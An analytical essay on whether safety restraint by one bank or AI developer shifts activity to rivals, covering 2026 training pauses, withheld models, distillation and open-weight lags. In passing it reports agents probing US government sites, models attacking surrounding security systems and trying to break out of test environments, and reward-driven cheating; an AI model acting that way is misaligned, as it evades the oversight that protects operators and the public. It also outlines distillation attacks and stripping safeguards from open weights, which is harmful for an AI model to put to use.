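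The 2008 data fit this argument. The harm was greatest when the lenders were broker-dealers and hedge funds, whose own funding could disappear quickly. Well-capitalized banks and nonbanks with more stable funding bought loans during the crisis, but not enough to offset the shock. Irani and colleagues decline to say whether nonbanks were good or bad for the economy overall, because they measured only some of the effects. For example, nonbanks may have made credit cheaper in normal years.

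The effect of the British leakage on total risk depends on how risky the new lender is. If a third of the lost lending moves, and each pound is half as risky at the new lender as at the old one, about 17% of the reduction in risk is lost. The new lender would have to be three times as risky as the old one to cancel the reduction. This calculation overstates the leakage if the regulated banks also became safer on the loans they kept, and understates it if the new lender borrows from those banks.

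Displacement can also have benefits outside the rule's aims. The cheaper funding that Gete and Reher traced to the liquidity rule created risks to financial stability, but it also raised homeownership. People who could buy a house because a nonbank relaxed its standards would count that as a benefit, at least until a recession made their payments hard to keep up. Whether the benefit outweighed the risk depends on how many of the new owners kept paying.

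Climate policy is a more complicated case because no capital rule required banks to withdraw from lending. In *Banking on Carbon*, Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala studied how lenders responded to carbon pricing policies, including California's emissions trading system. Affected companies with high emissions got shorter loans and paid higher interest rates, and shadow banks participated more in their loans. The effects were concentrated among privately held companies. The banks were protecting themselves against borrowers whose costs were about to rise.

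Other lenders replaced some of the credit that banks withheld, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped banks could cut off polluters' funding. But the replacement loans may also have kept some pollution from moving. In the Californian plant data, only companies that had trouble raising money moved production to other states, so a loan from a shadow bank might give a refinery's owner less reason to do so. This is a guess based on two separate studies, and testing it would require matching each company's loans to its plants.

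### Which loans move, and which risks stay

How easily a loan can be sold is the best predictor of whether lending will move from banks to less regulated lenders, known as shadow banks. Shadow banks made less than 20% of conforming mortgages, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, in 2008 and almost 50% in 2015. They gained little share of jumbo mortgages, which are too large for the two companies to buy. Lenders often have to keep jumbo mortgages for years, which requires steady funding of the kind banks get from depositors. Bank regulation changed in both markets, but shadow banks could sell their loans and use the money to make new ones only in the conforming market.

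In later work, once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak and colleagues built this difference into a model of the whole mortgage market. They found that disruptions to the market where lenders sell their loans, such as central bank purchases of mortgage securities, affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did. A forecast of displacement based only on how strict the bank rule is would miss the larger influence.

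Outsiders also avoid loans they cannot judge. Other banks bought 54% of the shares that American banks sold in term loans with few lenders, but only 10% in loans with many lenders, where nonbanks bought the rest. Loans with many lenders tend to go to larger companies about which more is publicly known. The bank that had arranged a loan and knew the borrower best almost never sold its share, and banks short of capital mostly sold loans whose borrowers they had weak ties to.

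Companies can move business more easily when they already operate somewhere the rule doesn't apply, as was the case for Californian companies with plants in other states. Some foreign banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. In early results, Aiyar and colleagues found that these groups shifted loans from the subsidiary to the branch when the FSA raised the subsidiary's requirement. The effect was stronger than the leakage between unrelated banks. Customers might not have noticed, because the same group was still lending to them.

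Credit lines hardly move to nonbanks. A credit line is a promise to lend up to an agreed amount whenever the borrower asks. When American banks sold shares of credit lines, other banks bought about 92% of them. Nonbanks avoid credit lines because the lender has to find cash at short notice, which is easier for banks because they have deposits and can borrow from the central bank.

As a result, nonbanks hold more of the loans, and banks promise them cash in an emergency. *Bank Lending NBFIs and the Changing Architecture of Credit* (2025), from the SFA, a trade association for the securitisation industry, uses Federal Reserve research to describe the change. Since 2012, American banks' on-balance-sheet funding to nonbanks has fallen from about $2.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Over the same period, the credit lines banks have promised to nonbanks have more than doubled, to about 3% of American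 GDP.

On the first measure, banks have become less exposed to nonbanks. But the unused part of a credit line becomes a loan when the nonbank needs money. Few nonbanks do in a calm year, but many may draw on their lines at once in a crisis, and the banks would have to lend to them just as their own losses were rising.

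## What happened when one AI developer held back

Irani and colleagues could trace corporate loans from banks to funds because American regulators keep a register of these loans. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of AI training, and no published study appears to have measured a leakage rate for an AI developer. The evidence comes from a few episodes in 2026 in which one company slowed down, withheld a model or refused a customer while its rivals were free to carry on.

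### Why restraint might fail or spread

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". These employees included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but it did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

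The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do.

Lost sales are only part of the argument. If a careful developer slows down and a careless one takes the lead, the careless one decides how the most powerful models work. Slowing down may also hurt defenders. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, but added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

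In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks restraint can also spread, through a "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy published safety techniques.

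One simple game can model both arguments. Two developers each choose to pace (slow down for safety) or race. If only one paces, it gains staff and customers worth b from the other. The table shows the first developer's payoff, using invented numbers.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 3 | 0 + b |
| Developer races | 4 − b | 1 |

When b is 0, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), which is the prisoner's dilemma. When b is above 1, it does better by pacing whatever its rival does. The disagreement is therefore about whether b is larger than what a developer gains by racing. That gain probably grows with the length of the slowdown, so b might exceed it for a two-week pause but not for a two-year one.

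Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a careful company leading the field speeds up everyone in it. The evidence for a large b is mostly Amodei's own account of recruiting, and Anthropic benefits if people believe that account.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused in July because of a security incident involving its own models. On 7 August the company also stopped some work on Astra, an upcoming model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered activities that did not yet meet new security rules.

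Anthropic was OpenAI's closest American rival, and the two companies' actions over the following months look like this:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Discloses the hack of Hugging Face, and soon pauses some training for two weeks | |
| July–August | | Pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own |
| 7 August | Pauses some work on Astra | |
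| 14 August | | Says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | Announces the two-week pause, with its largest planned run still on hold | |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run | |
| 31 August | | Fable 5.1 (general access) and Mythos 5.1 (approved partners) |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| 25 September | Pauses training of its latest models again | |
| 9 November | | Fable 5.2 (general access) and Mythos 5.2 (approved partners) |

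Anthropic released new models on 31 August, three days after OpenAI restarted its large run. Anthropic must have done most of the training before OpenAI's pause became public at the end of July. At most, it could have taken advantage of the news by hurrying the final stages.

Anthropic is also a poor comparison because it paused too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's assurance that it did not need one. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Google, Meta and Chinese developers also compete with OpenAI, so a leakage rate would have to count any extra training they did because of OpenAI's pause.

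OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers by pausing for two weeks. It released Astra on 3 September, and about a week later it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Even after the pause, OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. Some people may have gone to competitors when the plan closed, but that would have been because of a shortage of computing power rather than a safety limit.

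The lasting costs of OpenAI's safety measures may matter more than the pause, because a rival without such measures still avoids those costs after the pause ends. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It will not bill customers for the added computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

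The pause also delayed training without cancelling it, so it reduced risk only if the later training was safer. OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems when given very hard hacking tasks. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its hacking restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits several long-running alignment projects with making Astra better behaved, so the pause can explain only part of the improvement.

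Some people doubted that OpenAI paused for safety, including a commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* who suspected that the pause was cover for disappointing finances. If OpenAI would have slowed down anyway, the safety limit achieved no reduction, and a leakage rate could not be calculated because it divides by that reduction.

The second pause is better evidence against the strongest version of the prisoner's dilemma. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement could be difficult. On 25 September, OpenAI paused alone, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again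 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

So a leading developer can stop by itself, at least briefly and when it has embarrassing incidents to answer for. Whether it could stop for a year is unclear. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

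Anthropic's next models came 45 days after the second pause began. The gap between its releases had shortened from 83 days to 70. Anthropic may have sped up to exploit OpenAI's absence, which would be displacement, but the gap would also have shortened if AI research were getting faster everywhere. Two gaps are too few to tell these explanations apart, though comparing Anthropic's training plans from before and after it learned of the pause might do so.

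### Keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic did not make the model generally available. How long this kept the capability scarce depends on which other systems count as equivalent.

Anthropic itself put Fable 5 on general sale nine weeks later, on 9 June. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes it as a Mythos-tier model. Its safeguards were the main difference. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company felt comfortable with the release because it was "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

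OpenAI had released its nearest equivalent, GPT-5.6, by late July, about three and a half months after Anthropic's announcement. Nolan reports that US officials had judged its abilities similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models in June, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release and split access into tiers. No open-weight model matched Mythos 5 at hacking until November, about seven months after the announcement.

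Anthropic's argument implies a shorter head start. When it objected to the government's order in June, it named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a public model with comparable capability, according to Claude Marketplaces (2026). If that was right, the capability had been scarce for at most a little over nine weeks. But Anthropic was discussing only the capability that worried the government, which may have been much narrower than Mythos Preview's full range of abilities.

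None of these releases is good evidence that rivals sped up because Anthropic held back. OpenAI began testing GPT-5.6 internally on 30 April, according to *The OpenAI trajectory*, a personal blog. That was only 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI had probably planned the model well before the announcement. In a plan published that month, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking ability would not stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

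The announcement may even have led to negative leakage. Axios describes it as "jolting the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper", and officials then delayed OpenAI's model as well as Anthropic's. If Anthropic's warning contributed to the delay of OpenAI's model, its caution increased the limits on its main rival.

This differs from the mechanism Amodei describes, because the government forced OpenAI to wait, so recruits and customers didn't have to persuade it. It also hurt Anthropic, whose public model was offline for almost three weeks. A company that expects the same treatment might say less about what its next model can do.

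### A customer that went elsewhere

Of these episodes, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense comes closest to a customer being refused by one AI developer and turning to another. The department demanded unrestricted access to Claude, citing operational needs. Anthropic refused because it feared the department would use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then classified the company as a supply chain risk, which effectively barred military contractors and units from using its tools, according to it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent*.

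OpenAI signed a contract with the department on 27 February and is one of eight firms cleared to put their models on classified networks, according to *The OpenAI trajectory*. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, although the agreement also let the department use them for all lawful purposes, which may conflict with those limits. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the main questions the dispute has raised include what "any lawful use" provisions allow and who decides.

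Most military work for a language model is probably routine, such as summarising documents, and Anthropic was willing to do it. Moving that work to OpenAI changes who gets paid but shows little about the risk that Anthropic's restrictions targeted. The leakage rate depends on whether OpenAI's terms prevent the uses that Anthropic refused. If they do, little of that risk has moved. If they allow those uses, and the department uses OpenAI's models for them as much as it would have used Claude, leakage is about 100%. Outsiders can't easily observe classified work, so nobody can publicly estimate where the rate falls between these extremes.

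With eight approved suppliers, a second refusal would not have helped much either, because the department could have turned to a third company.

The episode is the best support for the prisoner's dilemma reading, because Anthropic lost the contract and the supply chain label also threatened its sales to every company that works for the military. In the game above, if pacing carries a penalty p, restraint is the better choice only when b exceeds 1 + p, rather than 1. The final size of the penalty is uncertain. Federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected a formal appeal in June and the case continued in federal court.

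### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models to improve future ones (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

The company also delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

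The 14-day wait slows research only a little because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. They lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. If it lets them work 10% faster, they lose about 1.4 days of progress, or 2% of the 70 days between Anthropic's last two releases. If it lets them work 50% faster, they lose 7 days, or 10%. A rival without the rule therefore gains little now. It would gain more if each new model were much better at research than the last, which is also when the rule would matter most for safety.

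Postponing pretraining by at least six weeks is a bigger sacrifice, and Amodei called it "very substantial". It could also prove more useful than the summer pauses as evidence about displacement. Those pauses followed incidents that alarmed the whole industry, so rivals had their own reasons to slow down. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that no incident had caused this delay. If competitors now change their plans, Anthropic's decision is more likely to be the cause.

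Amodei wants other companies to follow, but by early December they had had less than a week to respond. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready by January. An extension would be a better test, because competitors would have time to adjust their training plans.

### Staff, customers and imitation

Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Freedman argued that more researchers would have left without the August pause. That argument fits Amodei's claim that staff reward restraint, but it is one outsider's judgement.

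Staff can also leave without benefiting any company. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". In the game, b depends on people moving from the less careful company to the more careful one. If the most worried researchers leave both, neither company gains an advantage over the other, and those who remain may be less inclined to push for caution.

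Customers have sometimes reacted badly when a developer limited its AI. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable one. Researchers and developers who found this in a 319-page safety document accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic walked back the policy a day after launch. Much of the anger was about the secrecy, so an openly announced limit might have been better received. Still, these customers wanted a more capable product, and nothing here suggests that they would have paid extra for a more restricted one.

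Apparent imitation is the easiest part of the Race to the Top to find in the record, but it is hard to prove that one developer copied another. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, built systems that watch for agents trying to break out of their test environments, and asked the independent evaluator METR to review what had gone wrong. OpenAI also offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

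But the two companies had similar problems and might have arrived at similar solutions independently. Both traced part of the trouble to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating. OpenAI's own framework already required strong safeguards for a model as capable as Astra.

Some people in the industry credited "Pacing the Frontier" with the pauses. The timing makes this doubtful for OpenAI's first pause, because the company stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face hack, which it disclosed a week before the statement appeared. The statement may have made it easier to admit to a pause, since both companies endorsed it within hours and a slowdown no longer suggested that only one of them was in trouble. If so, it reduced the disadvantages of pacing, which is another way to make the dilemma less severe.

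### Permission to relax when a rival does not follow

Companies have also planned for the possibility that their competitors will not hold back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

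The reasoning is the same as in the leakage formula. If dangerous users can already get what they want elsewhere, a strict safeguard prevents little total harm, so removing it adds little. But every developer can apply this reasoning to itself. Ten companies that each add a small amount of risk may together add a lot, especially if their safeguards fail in different ways and an attacker needs only one failure.

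Standards can fall only so far when a clause requires a developer to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a careless competitor is at 40. OpenAI could go down to 41. If the competitor had the same clause, it could not respond by dropping to 30, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. Two companies bound by the clause therefore cannot keep lowering each other's standards. But if a third company without the clause has weak safeguards, the two more careful companies could both drop to just above its level.

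In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its safeguards, the opposite of what the clause allows, while Anthropic was publicly saying it had no need to pause. But OpenAI also said that month that it was rewriting the framework. How much one careless developer can weaken the limits at others will depend partly on whether the new version keeps the clause and how strong a rival's safeguards must be to count as "comparable".

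## How capability passes from limited to unlimited models

OpenAI's clause matters only if a developer with weaker safeguards can build a model that is just as dangerous. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have stayed within months of the American leaders with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from the leaders, a limit on the leaders may slow the Chinese companies too.

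### Routes from one developer to another

American and Chinese companies learn from each other's published research. The essay *America First* points out that American companies have adopted techniques that Chinese ones pioneered. Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, including which ideas failed. Companies can also share suppliers. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, American firms that make training tasks for AI models are reportedly selling them to Chinese developers.

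Knowing that something can be done also helps other developers do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. A developer that announces a new ability but withholds the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, still shows others that the ability is achievable.

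More capability passes through a model's weights than through any other route. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the whole model at once, and a developer that publishes weights gives everyone the same starting point. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by extending the later stages of GLM-5.2's training without changing the base model. Anyone with enough compute and skill could have tried the same with GLM-5.2's published weights.

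Distillation needs only a model's answers. A developer might collect a strong model's worked solutions to thousands of physics problems, then train its own model to predict those solutions word by word. The student learns ways of reasoning that the teacher acquired through much more expensive training. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. However, a student much smaller than its teacher is also much less capable. On problems from a hard mathematics contest, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

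Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by leaving out the monitoring and training away the refusals. Company reports on misuse describe actors who use several models, so one model without safeguards may help with a step that the others refused.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Some open developers wait briefly before releasing a model's weights. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

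### How many months open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills, with six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photos of furniture assembly.

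The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, borrows a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and in May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Both models were released in April.

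AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and had models attack simulated company networks step by step.

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. The table includes results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and a calculation from *How far behind is open-source AI?* based on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

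| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all skills | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
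| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from the open models' own developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and American companies do this too. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

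The lag also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but it was well behind at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. In May, ten weeks before Kimi K3's release, Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took the release as a sign of how quickly a lead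 can shrink, but Kimi K3's results don't prove him wrong about hacking.

A model can be months behind the leading models and still be good enough for the job. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A weaker model can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

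Open models have become more useful for ordinary work than the lag alone would suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

The lag has no single trend, since Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag grew by a month while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro repeated it about seven months later, at least on simulated networks, so the jump did not lengthen the lag much.

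These figures all compare release dates, which a safety limit can change without changing what any developer is able to build. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helps build the open model Olmo, thinks Z.ai releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a closed model is tested for three months and an open one is released as soon as it is finished, a four-month gap between their releases means the open model was finished seven months after the closed one. If the leading developers tested for longer, followers would appear to catch up even if they were working no faster.

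### What American developers have reported

OpenAI claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models. Goldstein and Salib noted at the time, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), that OpenAI had published no evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI repeated the claim in a memo to a US House committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo. Their article gives no figure for the amount of alleged distillation.

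Later that month, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that broke its terms. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google described a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said it had recognised the attack as it happened.

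Outsiders cannot check these counts, though Anthropic says that other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the conclusion. Its *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers stay close through talent, gaps in chip export controls and distillation, and that closing off the last two could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The forecast gives no separate figure for chips or distillation.

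### How much of the followers' progress distillation explains

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much training data they contain. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange and estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot of material, since the Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data is most useful. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference.

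Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where another model's answers cannot replace a model's own attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that copied answers mostly help a model get started in a new field, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, who are suspected of copying Fable 5, also probably had too little time to learn from it. Anthropic released it one week before GLM-5.2 came out and five weeks before Kimi K3.

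Epoch AI gives distillation more weight. Its analysis suggests that training on a stronger model's outputs could let a developer match broad abilities with several times less compute. That would offset much of a tenfold compute disadvantage, though probably not all of it. The evidence predates the models of summer 2026, and Epoch AI calls it patchy.

A crude comparison of the companies' results counts against the simplest version of the theory, that copying Claude was the main reason for success. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but the open-weight models that stood out in the summer came from Moonshot and from Z.ai, which was not among the three companies Anthropic named. Z.ai may still have used distillation, since Anthropic could count only what it had detected on its own models by February.

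Kimi K3's uneven results are harder to interpret. The Decoder suggests that its poor hacking scores support the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. This is plausible because training data taken from a guarded model will contain many good answers about web design and few about hacking. But Moonshot may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. Four months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, whose hacking answers Anthropic gave only to approved organisations. Moonshot must have got that ability some other way, perhaps from its own training, from another company's model, or by building on partly copied general coding skills.

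### Would followers slow down too?

*America First* asks how much each new model from outside the United States depends on the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, American companies could slow most of the field on their own, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and proposes that researchers start measuring the share. Some people hold two popular views, that Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and that they would overtake the United States if it slowed down, but the first makes the second less likely.

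As a hypothetical example, suppose a follower is six months behind the leaders and both normally gain a month's worth of capability each month. The leaders then work at half speed for a year, losing six months of progress. If a share s of the follower's progress comes from the leaders' new public capabilities, the follower loses 6 × s months of progress.

| Share (s) | Follower's progress in the year | Gap at the end |
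|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months' worth | None |
| 0.2 | 10.8 months' worth | 1.2 months |
| 0.8 | 7.2 months' worth | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 6 months' worth | 6 months |

If s is 0.8, the follower loses 0.8 months of progress for every month the leaders give up, so leakage is −80%. If s is 0, leakage is zero because the follower works no faster than it would have anyway. It still catches up, and from then on the leaders' limit no longer determines how capable the best available model is.

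Positive leakage requires the limit to speed the follower up, for example by sending it customers whose money pays for more compute. If this adds e months of progress for each month that the leaders give up, then

L = e − s

Leakage is −20% when e is 0.1 and s is 0.3, and +20% when the two values are swapped. If a month of progress is more dangerous at the follower because the follower has fewer safeguards, both figures grow in proportion.

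The calculation overstates the effect of short limits. A follower six months behind can already learn from public models better than its own, so a slowdown at the frontier might not affect it for months. OpenAI's two-week pause was probably much too short to slow anyone this way. How long a follower can keep improving by training on older models depends on whether they work as well for this as new ones. MiniMax's rapid switch suggests that it preferred the newest model, but Lambert's experience with open models suggests that older or smaller ones may be good enough.

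What the leaders limit also matters. *America First* raises the possibility of releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing to develop them internally, which would slow followers and preserve the American lead. But slower releases would do nothing about accidents with unreleased models. A limit on training also addresses those accidents and leaves followers less to copy later.

Interconnected argues that restricting access to the best American models would be only a temporary setback, and that independent Chinese companies would suffer most, while large technology companies could fall back on data from their own products. This prediction can be tested because Anthropic has tightened its defences against distillation since February. The companies that relied most on Claude should since have lost ground to those that relied on it less. If they recovered within a few months, s is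 small. The comparison would have to allow for differences in compute and for companies that switched to another teacher model.

Comparing lags across skills could also help show whether followers depend on public capabilities. If they do, their lag should grow most in the skills that leaders withhold. The current figures are inconclusive. Epoch AI reports a longer lag for hacking, which leaders restrict, than for skills overall, but it also reports a longer lag for furniture assembly, which nobody restricts. And the hacking lag that AISI measured was already longer in 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

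The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with other companies' outputs and once without, and compare the results. An open developer could do this at a small scale, but the result might not hold for the largest models. For those, researchers would need the followers' training records, which would show how much of the data came from American models but not how well the followers could have replaced that data.

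## Whether AI development and use move between countries

A company facing an AI limit can stay where it is and rent computing power abroad, or launch a product in one market and hold it back in another. Users can get around a national ban without leaving home. Relocating the company is probably the hardest move, though politicians who fear that a limit will fail often picture it.

### Companies

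American companies build most of the leading closed models. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop them from leaving and probably would. A company might want to leave because of a strict safety law or a dispute like Anthropic's with the Department of Defense. To escape the government's influence, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights abroad. If it kept renting computing power from American cloud providers, the government would still have leverage over it.

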